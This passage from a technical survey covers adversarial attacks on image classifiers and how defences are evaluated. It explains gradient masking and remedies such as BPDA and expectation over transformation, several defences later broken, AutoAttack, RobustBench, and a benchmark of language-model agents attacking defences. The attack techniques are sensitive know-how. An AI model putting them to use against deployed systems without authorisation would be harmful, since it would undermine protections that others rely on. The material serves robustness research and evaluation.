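TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates being right from being stable. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) gives the loss as

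$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(p(x) \, \| \, p(x + \delta)\right),$$

where $p$ is the network's list of class probabilities and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one such list is from another. Suppose there are two classes, and the true one gets probability 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the perturbed one. The first term is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23, so with $\beta = 5$ the instability counts about eleven times as much as the ordinary loss. The second term doesn't involve the true label, which makes it a natural fit for unlabelled photographs. In the 1,440 training configurations of the same study, all starting from pretrained networks, TRADES did better overall than training on PGD-style examples alone, most clearly for large networks.

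In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then declines, even though the training loss keeps falling and clean accuracy holds steady. Early stopping counters this robust overfitting by regularly attacking a held-out set of images during training and keeping the weights with the highest robust accuracy on them. Goodfellow and colleagues did much the same in 2014, when they found that the error on clean validation images had levelled off but the error on adversarial ones had not.

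Adding training data addresses the cause of the same problem, and most of the added data now comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step from a random starting pattern. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues varied the share of generated images in CIFAR-10 training and tested with 40-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 56.9% with real images alone, 73.8% with a mix that was 90% generated, and 73.6% with generated images alone. The size of the gain is surprising because the generator had itself learned only from CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues suspect that image quality is not the whole explanation, and point to earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

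During training, Huang and colleagues also push the classifier's internal activations on an attacked image towards those of a frozen diffusion model on a lightly noised copy of the original. Without any generated images, this raised a CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% and its robust accuracy from 55.3% to 57.7%. When they replaced the diffusion model with a classifier pretrained on noisy images, robust accuracy was lower than with no guidance, so the benefit seems to come from the diffusion model having learned to generate images rather than from its exposure to noise.

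### Transformers, cost and the best recent results

Until recently, the best CIFAR-10 networks were all wide convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. Wu and colleagues argue that transformers had failed on small datasets because they overfit, and that training on generated data prevents this. Their smaller transformer scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for a convolutional network with three times as many parameters. A larger transformer, trained five times as long, reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% robust accuracy.

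That result, from 2025, appears to be the best on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. RobustBench lists a slightly higher AutoAttack score, 75.3%, for the MeanSparse network, but an attack adapted to the network's design lowers it to 73.1%. In 2026, Huang and colleagues reached 72.0% with a smaller transformer.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists Swin-L, a large transformer, with 79.7% clean and 62.3% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255. Those figures come from 1,000 images, so the robust accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Huang and colleagues obtained 76.3% clean and 56.4% robust accuracy with a convolutional network less than half the size.

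*A Guide to Robust Generalization* covers six tasks with little training data. Convolutional networks with ordinary pretraining on large datasets often did best on these tasks, ahead of transformers.

Adversarial training takes a great deal of computing. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes roughly ten times as much computing as ordinary training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train the network that scored 73.7%. By a standard rule of thumb, training a language model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about $4 \times 10^{22}$, so this classifier, which sorts thumbnail pictures into ten classes, took a few per cent of the computing needed to train a small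 language model. The best transformer of Wu and colleagues would have needed about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, based on their reported training speed and counting 50,000 images as one pass over the training data.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training made the 2017 network more robust but lowered its accuracy on unperturbed images by eight percentage points, and researchers have since debated whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

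The earlier example of an image with two values shows why robustness might reduce clean accuracy. The second value was an excellent guide to the class, but an attacker could reverse it. Ignoring that value lowers a classifier's clean accuracy from 98.7% to 84.1% but raises its accuracy under attack from 9% to about 84%. If real photographs contain features like that, as the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues suggest, a robust network cannot rely on them.

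The measured gap in clean accuracy is also large. *VanillaBench* compares 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. When the two had exactly the same design, networks trained for the $\ell_\infty$ budget were on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, and those trained for the weaker $\ell_2$ budget were 4.0 points less accurate. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. If anything, these figures understate the loss of accuracy, since many of the robust networks were trained on millions of generated images and the ordinary ones mostly were not.

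However, robustness does not always require a loss of accuracy. If images of different classes always lie more than $2\epsilon$ apart, the balls of radius $\epsilon$ around them don't overlap, so some classifier labels every ball correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units can represent such a function. The classes do overlap in the two-value example, so the question is whether classes of photographs overlap in the same way. People correctly label nearly all slightly perturbed photographs, which suggests that these classes mostly don't overlap.

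Adversarial training has sometimes even improved accuracy on clean images. In the 2014 experiments, a large maxout network had a clean error of 1.14% on MNIST without adversarial training and 0.78% with it. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and that network had been overfitting.

More persuasive evidence comes from CIFAR-10, where the best robust accuracy on RobustBench rose by 30 points between 2018 and 2024, while the clean accuracy of those networks rose from 87% to 94%. The two could not have risen together if the early gap had been purely a trade-off, so much of it must have come from too little data and poor training methods. Raising $\beta$, the TRADES setting that is supposed to control the trade-off, doesn't help much either. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 3 to 6, clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points and robust accuracy by 0.6.

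Their best network reaches 95.8% accuracy on unperturbed images, a point higher than the ordinarily trained network that RobustBench lists for comparison, but the best ordinarily trained classifiers reach 99.5%. No one has closed this gap on CIFAR-10 or shown that it can't be closed.

### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

If scale has helped this much, more of it might finish the job. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training convolutional networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images of varying quality. To the results they fitted a formula of a kind that researchers use for language models:

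$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite data. $B$ and $E$ depend on how closely the generated images match real ones.

According to the formula, network size and data should grow at about the same rate when the images are good, and the previous record holder was too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computing, beat that 267-million-parameter network by about a point.

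It also predicts that robust accuracy at 8/255 levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of 2024. This computing estimate is not very reliable, because it extrapolates across nine orders of magnitude from one family of networks and one training recipe. Bartoldson and colleagues also looked for an independent explanation of the accuracy ceiling.

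They took the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack and asked three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to label them. The people were right on about 64% of the attacked images. If they had labelled all the other images correctly, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By that standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had in effect changed the object shown to a different animal or vehicle. The rest no longer showed anything clearly. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

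This undermines the assumption that a budget of 8/255 is too small to change what a CIFAR-10 image shows. The attacks targeted a very robust network, and attacks on robust networks tend to produce changes that are meaningful to people too. The size of the effect is uncertain, however, because there were only three raters, all from the research team. They mislabelled more than a tenth of the same images before any attack, so the perturbations can't account for all their errors.

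People and robust networks sometimes make the same mistakes. Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers label images the way people do, using ImageNet classes. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers tested matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another. The design forces an average of 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers can agree with any given choice. The result therefore shows only that none of the four was noticeably closer to people than the others.

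Their results for 17 other robust classifiers are more informative because those classifiers were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% agreement between people.

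## Defences that only appeared robust

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers clean accuracy, so researchers have proposed hundreds of other defences. Few have withstood a careful attack. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty that passed peer review and later turned out not to work. Typically the designers had tested their defence with a standard attack such as PGD. The attack ran as intended but found few adversarial examples, because the gradients it followed did not lead to them.

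Gradient masking makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. It can arise during training. The network trained on FGSM examples in the previous section kept 95% accuracy under FGSM but fell to 0% under PGD. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) uses a narrower term, obfuscated gradients, for masking that results from how a defence is built. It distinguishes three causes and describes how an attacker can overcome each.

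### Three causes and their remedies

Some defences contain a step with no useful derivative. Suppose one rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A value of 0.52 becomes 0.5, as do all the values close to it, so the slope is zero and backpropagation returns a gradient of zero for every pixel. Adversarial examples still exist, however. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, an attacker can raise 0.52 to 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. The network's input then changes by 0.1, more than three times the attacker's change to the pixel.

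The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the defence exactly as designed on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the awkward step $g$ with a smooth function that resembles it. If $g(x) \approx x$, as with rounding or noise removal, the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

$$\nabla_x L(\theta, g(x), y) \approx \nabla_v L(\theta, v, y) \Big|_{v = g(x)}$$

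The attacker computes the gradient at the rounded image and uses it to change the original one. In the example, a few small steps take the value from 0.52 past 0.55. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more of them. The forward pass has to stay exact. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on the forward pass as well, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

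Other defences resize the image, shift it or add noise at random before each classification. Two gradients computed at the same image then differ, and either may depend more on the random draw than on the image. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many draws $t$ at every step, a technique called expectation over transformation, or EOT. It works because the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients:

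$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_t\left[L(\theta, t(x), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x L(\theta, t(x), y)\right]$$

Suppose one entry of the gradient is normally distributed with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 1. A single draw has the right sign 54% of the time, while the mean of 100 draws does 84% of the time.

The third cause is depth. Some defences clean an image by running a network repeatedly, with each output as the next input. The loop acts as one very deep network during backpropagation, and the chain rule multiplies the gradient by a factor for each pass. A hundred factors of 0.9 shrink a gradient to 0.00003 of its size, and a hundred factors of 1.1 enlarge it almost 14,000 times. The attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the cleaning function $g$ leaves unchanged. If a differentiable function $h$ produces such images, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$, the attacker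 can adjust $z$ without differentiating $g$.

### Larger logits, same decisions

A gradient can also disappear in the last step, where the softmax turns logits into probabilities. Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive constant preserves their order, so every image, perturbed or not, keeps its predicted label, and the true robust accuracy stays the same. But the cross-entropy gradient weights the gradient of each logit by $p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]$, and these weights change a great deal. The table gives them for logits of 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct, in the 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use.

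| Logits multiplied by | True class's probability | Coefficient, true class | Coefficient, second class | Coefficient, third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | −0.335 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.000045 | 0.000045 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 20 | 1 after rounding | 0 | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ | $4 \times 10^{-18}$ |
| 200 | 1 after rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Small coefficients alone do little harm to PGD under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, because it uses only the signs of the gradient, but rounding can make the attack fail. At a factor of 20, the true class's probability rounds to 1, so that term drops out of the gradient and the attack no longer targets the true class's logit. At a factor of 200, every coefficient is zero, so the sign of the gradient is zero too. PGD then never leaves its starting point, and the evaluator counts the image as robust.

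Croce and Hein divided the logits of the CIFAR-10 network mentioned earlier by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, then attacked 1,000 test images with 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031. PGD was ineffective with the original logits, and rescaling alone made the robustness measurement much more accurate. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* had already reported in 2016 that large logits could make gradients vanish.

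An evaluator can change the loss instead of searching for the right constant. The margin loss leaves out the softmax and therefore doesn't saturate, although Croce and Hein point out that a sufficiently extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle mask its gradients too. Their DLR loss divides one difference of logits by another, so the scale cancels.

### Nine defences from one conference

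To find out how common masking was, Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They left out two defences with proofs and one that claimed only black-box robustness, but kept one method meant for detecting adversarial examples rather than resisting them. They attacked each defence within its own threat model. On ImageNet, they tried the harder task of making the classifier output a randomly chosen target class.

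| Method | Images | Budget | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding pixel values as strings of bits | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| Detecting attacks from the geometry of activations | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 5% |
| Transforming the image, for example by compression | ImageNet | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 0% |
| Dropping activations at random | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
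| Resizing and padding at random | ImageNet | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 0% |
| Cleaning the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 9% |
| Redrawing the image with a generative network | MNIST | 0.005 ($\ell_2$) | 55% |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 ($\ell_\infty$) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 ($\ell_\infty$) | 15% |

(The $\ell_2$ budgets here are root-mean-square changes per value. The designers of three methods had proposed combining them with adversarial training, and the table shows those methods without it.)

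The first seven defences all masked their gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of them as completely broken and the MNIST defence as partially broken. The principle behind the MNIST defence gives no robustness, but imperfections in its generative network hindered an attack that should have broken it completely. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not contradict the published claims for PGD training.

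Re-implementing the defences took five times as long as attacking them. This is one reason Carlini and colleagues, in their 2019 guidelines, ask designers to release their code and the exact network they tested.

### Attacks made for the defence

Adaptive attacks broke these defences. To make one, an attacker studies the particular defence, asks why existing attacks might fail on it and changes them accordingly. Running PGD for longer with its usual settings would not have been enough. Carlini and colleagues consider testing against adaptive attacks the most important part of a defence paper, because even strong existing attacks have been tuned on existing defences and there is a good chance that they will do badly on a new one. They give a defence very little credit for resisting an attacker who doesn't know it exists. Carlini and Wagner had used such an attacker in a 2017 study, but only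 to show that some defences failed even then. They later regretted not making this purpose explicit and asked others not to cite the study in support of such tests.

Designers then began to report their own adaptive attacks, but these were often too weak. In 2020, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* presented attacks that defeated thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, even though the designers had tried to test them adaptively. The thirteen were chosen to cover a range of strategies. The paper also recommends reading a defence's code, because published descriptions are often imperfect.

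Part of the problem is that defences are tested mainly by their designers, who have to try to break something they spent months building. Few other people try. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that one paper re-evaluated old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2026 that many evaluations still lack rigour.

### Warning signs

Some measurements should make an evaluator suspicious because they contradict what must be true of the best possible attack. For example, if FGSM fools a classifier on more images than PGD does, PGD is not working properly. PGD can produce every perturbation that FGSM can, so it has probably got stuck at a low local maximum of the loss.

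A result in which a black-box attack beats a white-box attack is suspect for a similar reason, since the white-box attacker could have run the same attack. When a transfer attack succeeds more often, it is probably because the substitute model has usable gradients and the defended model does not. Carlini and colleagues suggest using the defence's undefended baseline as the substitute and computing examples that it misclassifies with high confidence.

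Accuracy that rises with the budget is another sign of a faulty attack, and so is accuracy that stays above zero when the budget is unlimited. With an unlimited budget, the attacker can replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so if the search still fails, the cause is something other than robustness. The guidelines therefore call for a plot of accuracy against budget that extends far enough for accuracy to reach zero.

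Random search is a cruder check. If the gradient attack finds no adversarial example for an image but 100,000 random perturbations within the budget include one, the gradient attack needs improvement, because adversarial examples are normally far too rare to find by chance.

The most informative comparison is with attacks that never compute a gradient. Some of them estimate it from the classifier's outputs, by moving the image a small distance $h$ in a direction $u$ and back again:

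$$\frac{L(\theta, x + hu, y) - L(\theta, x - hu, y)}{2h}$$

A finite-difference estimate can recover a slope that backpropagation misses. For the rounding defence, with a pixel value of 0.52 and $h = 0.05$, the two test values are 0.57 and 0.47. These round to 0.6 and 0.5, so the estimated slope is $0.1/0.1 = 1$, while the exact derivative is zero.

Attacks that rely on the classifier's probabilities can also be stopped by a defence that rounds or thresholds its outputs. Decision-based attacks need only the label. The Boundary Attack of 2017 moves along the boundary between the right label and a wrong one, trying random changes and rejecting unsuitable ones to get gradually closer to the original image. It uses no loss or gradient, so a defence has few ways to block it by accident. It needs many more queries, but the perturbations it finds are often about as small as those of the best white-box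 attacks.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing gradient-based and gradient-free attacks image by image. Gradient-free attacks should succeed on very few images where gradient-based attacks fail, and those images are worth inspecting for a common cause. The check is weak for randomised defences, on which gradient-free attacks did poorly in 2019. For these defences, it helps to fix the random draw first. If the gradient-based attack still fails, it is probably faulty. Once it succeeds, the evaluator can reintroduce the randomness step by step.

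Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a defence works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) complain that researchers had begun to treat five of the signs as a sufficient test for masking. They argue that the signs don't cover every case, and they focus on defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had already acknowledged that the signs were incomplete when they proposed them. Croce and Hein also found papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines and still overestimated robustness.

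### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A recent example of a masked defence that looked convincing comes from *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). The defence needs no adversarial training. It makes copies of the image at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, adds noise and small random shifts and colour changes, and gives the network all the copies at once. It also reads a prediction from several layers, not just the last. The researchers had noticed that when an attack changes the network's output from dog to car, the intermediate layers mostly still represent a dog.

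A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It first subtracts each layer's largest logit from all of that layer's logits, so that no layer dominates. It then subtracts each class's largest remaining value across the layers from all of that class's values. In the released code, a class's final score is its third-highest value, so an attacker gains little by fooling one layer very thoroughly.

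They reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, and 78% and 51% after adding light adversarial training. They also found that attacks with no limit on perturbation size produced images that people could recognise as the target class, whereas such attacks on ordinary networks usually produce only noise. This suggested that the model's gradients were informative.

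Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that two existing diagnostic tests would have indicated a problem with the defence's original evaluation. In the first, a plot of the loss around an image showed many sharp spikes, most of which vanished when they fixed the random draw. The second test replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then runs the original attack. The attack found these examples only 60% of the time.

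They then built up an adaptive attack in stages, using networks trained with the public code.

| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version without CrossMax, transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

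CrossMax takes each class's score from whichever layer ranks third, and that layer keeps changing during an attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this to hinder attackers. It obstructed gradient descent but did not remove the adversarial examples. The attack's largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average, attacking that version and using the resulting images on the real defence.

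The figures come from 100 test images, so they could be off by several points, but the conclusion would be the same. Zhang and colleagues could not test the networks behind the highest claims, including the adversarially trained ones, because those networks were not public. Every technique they used already existed, as the 2020 study of thirteen defences had led them to expect. One of those thirteen, ME-Net, had also produced interpretable perturbations and turned out to have little robustness. Robust networks often have gradients that make sense to people, but a network with such gradients isn't necessarily robust.

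Zhang and colleagues' own first version was wrong in the other direction, making the defence look even weaker than it is. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured the budget for each from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so some perturbations were ten times too large. Fort found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images to disk and use a separate program to check them against the original images and the original defence, a simple precaution that would suit any evaluation.

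### Language models as evaluators

If breaking a defence takes patience and known techniques more than new ideas, a language model might be able to do it. The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* tests this. Its designers started from 612,495 research papers, filtered them by program and by hand to 211 varied defences with public code, and tried to run them all. Most still would not run after several hours of effort, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The designers then added 24 tidy implementations from a self-study course on attacking defences.

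The agent, a language model that can write and run code, receives the defence's paper and code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. An attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to less than half of what it was on the original images. Without further guidance, the models of early 2025 broke almost none of the defences, so the designers divided the task into four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, apply FGSM, then extend the attack to many iterations. The conference version by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added newer models from Anthropic.

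| Agent | Course exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Much of the difficulty was ordinary software trouble. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research implementations running, made 22 differentiable, and completed the FGSM step on 13 and the full attack on 11. In the first round of tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library. Gradient masking also caused failures. One agent handled a non-differentiable step by writing a gradient that returned the sum of the pixels, which was not zero but gave the attack no useful direction. On "Ensemble everything everywhere", the best result in the first round lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 83.7%, while the human evaluators had lowered it to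 about 11%.

A perfect score on this benchmark is probably impossible, because some of the defences work. For example, the benchmark includes a TRADES network, and TRADES keeps 53% accuracy on RobustBench, well over half its clean accuracy. The 37% figure therefore understates the share of breakable defences that the agents broke. The figure also dates from mid-2025, and agents have improved greatly since. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working on the related problem of white-box attacks on language models devised methods that outperformed more than thirty existing ones.

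## AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboards

Adaptive attacks take skill and time to build, and two evaluators may build attacks of very different strength for the same defence. In 2020 Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as an easier test to run first. It applies four attacks with the same settings to every network, so evaluators do not have to tune a step size and cannot choose one that favours the defence. Croce and Hein recommended it as the minimum test for any new defence and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

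### PGD without a step size to choose

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with large steps and shrinks them when progress stalls. Its only free setting is the number of steps, which AutoAttack fixes at 100.

The first step size is $2\epsilon$. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget this is the full width of the allowed range, so one step can take a pixel value from one edge to the other. Each update also carries over part of the previous one. If $s^{(k)}$ is the step PGD would take from the current image $x^{(k)}$, and $\Pi$ is projection onto the allowed set, then

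$$z^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + s^{(k)}\right), \qquad x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(z^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right).$$

The last term is the momentum. The new move is three quarters of the PGD step plus a quarter of the previous move, which steadies the search while the steps are large.

At fixed checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch leaves time to explore the allowed set, and the later, shorter ones refine the best region found. APGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

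- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

After halving the step size, APGD restarts the search from the image with the highest loss so far. In the worked example for PGD, the attack ended up jumping between two points, and only half the steps raised the loss. This is less than 75%, so APGD would halve the step size and continue from the better point. A cycle with several small climbs and one sharp drop could satisfy the 75% rule, but it would never reach a new best loss, so the other condition would trigger the halving.

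Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ budgets. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. The exceptions were mainly defences with masked gradients, on which constant steps of $2\epsilon$ worked best. The most reliable version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%, and APGD lowered this only slightly, to 54.0%. Replacing the cross-entropy with a new loss lowered it to 48.5%, so the loss mattered much more than the step size.

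### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

The new loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. With the logits sorted from largest to smallest as $z_{(1)} \ge z_{(2)} \ge z_{(3)} \ge \dots$, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The numerator, with its minus sign, is the margin loss. Adding the same number to every logit leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant multiplies both differences by that constant, which cancels, so the loss stays the same. For logits of 2, 1 and 0 with the first class correct, the loss is $-(2-1)/(2-0) = -0.5$. It is still $-0.5$ when the logits are multiplied by 200, the factor that turned every coefficient of the cross-entropy gradient into zero.

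The DLR loss lies between $-1$ and 0 when the network's prediction is correct and is positive only when the prediction is wrong. Across the networks that Croce and Hein tested, the plain margin loss lowered accuracy by up to 21 points less than the DLR loss did, and never by more than 5 points more.

AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which it runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image:

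$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\right)}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may rank third. With the old one, the fraction would then be $(z_y - z_t)/(z_y - z_t) = 1$ for every nearby image, and the attack would have no gradient to follow. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet. The nine targeted runs found more adversarial examples than five untargeted restarts on 35 of 36 CIFAR and ImageNet networks, in one case lowering accuracy by a further 12 points. Part of that advantage may come from the additional runs.

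### FAB and Square Attack

While APGD searches for the highest loss within the budget, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, or FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It succeeds if that perturbation fits the budget. At each step, FAB approximates the boundary between the true class and another class as flat and moves the image towards it. It takes its gradients from the logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't stop it. The original version needs the gradient of every logit at every step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses a targeted version, again with nine target classes.

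Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, runs the network on the result, and keeps the change if it moves the scores closer to a misclassification. It can query the network up to 5,000 times per image. This search is usually less efficient than following the gradient on an undefended or adversarially trained network, but gradient masking doesn't affect it.

The table shows accuracy under each attack, as a percentage of the whole test set, for six of the networks in the 2020 evaluation. Bold marks the lowest accuracy under a single attack in each row.

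| Network | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, CIFAR-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | **44.3** | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| PGD training, MNIST | 98.5 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | **88.6** | 88.5 |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | **40.7** | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 92.8 | 59.1 | 33.6 | **31.2** | 64.2 | 29.4 |
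| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 2.1 | **0.5** | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | **20.4** | 18.5 |

Croce and Hein rescaled the logits of the "neural level sets" network to make PGD work. The cross-entropy attack barely lowered this network's accuracy, while the other three attacks cut it to less than 50%. K-Winners-Take-All keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. FAB found no adversarial examples on that network, and Square Attack, which uses random search, did better than any gradient attack. Square Attack was also the most effective attack on the MNIST networks.

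An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack runs them in the order of the columns and gives each attack only the images that are still correctly classified. This takes less computing than running every attack on every image and gives the same result. The combined score can be well below that of the best single attack, as with bilateral adversarial training. The targeted DLR version of APGD would be the safest attack to use alone. It was at most 12 points behind the best attack on each network, while FAB was as much as 59 points behind, Square Attack 70 and APGD with the cross-entropy 89.

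### The evaluation of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, most of them from leading conferences. On 48 of the 49 networks without randomness, it measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. On the remaining network, it measured 0.03 points above the published 52.81%, which came from an attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

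AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of most ordinary adversarially trained models by 2 to 6 percentage points. Larger drops changed how defences ranked. Adversarial interpolation training had a reported robust accuracy of 68.7% on CIFAR-10, far above that of the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, but AutoAttack reduced it to 36.5%, below that network's 44.0%. The robust accuracy of one MNIST defence fell from 64.3% to zero.

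These figures are still upper bounds, and for most networks nobody knows how loose they are. One MNIST network in the evaluation has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. AutoAttack measured 93.96%, so it overestimated the true figure by at most 0.64 points. This small gap may not be typical, because the network was trained to make such proofs possible and may also be unusually easy to attack well.

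For randomised defences, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step. They left out FAB because it stops almost exactly on the decision boundary, where a small random change in the classifier restores the right label. In nine tests of such defences, the scores were 5.9 to 37.7 points below the published ones.

### RobustBench's rules

A one-off evaluation goes out of date, so in the same year Croce and colleagues started RobustBench, a permanent leaderboard. A network's designers submit its weights and a public paper, and the organisers run AutoAttack on the network themselves. They list scores they haven't checked only temporarily and mark them as unverified.

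RobustBench accepts a network only if its gradients are generally not zero, its output involves no randomness, and it doesn't solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. These rules keep out most designs that obfuscate gradients. An evaluator can attack such designs with BPDA or by averaging over the randomness, but has to adapt the attack to each defence because no standard version works reliably on all of them. Randomness also makes robust accuracy harder to define, since the same image may get different labels on different runs.

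The rules exclude some randomised classifiers that have valid certificates. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the leaderboard, but they would rather have reliable scores for a restricted group than unreliable ones for all classifiers. They promise to lift a restriction once someone finds a dependable standard test for the defences it excludes.

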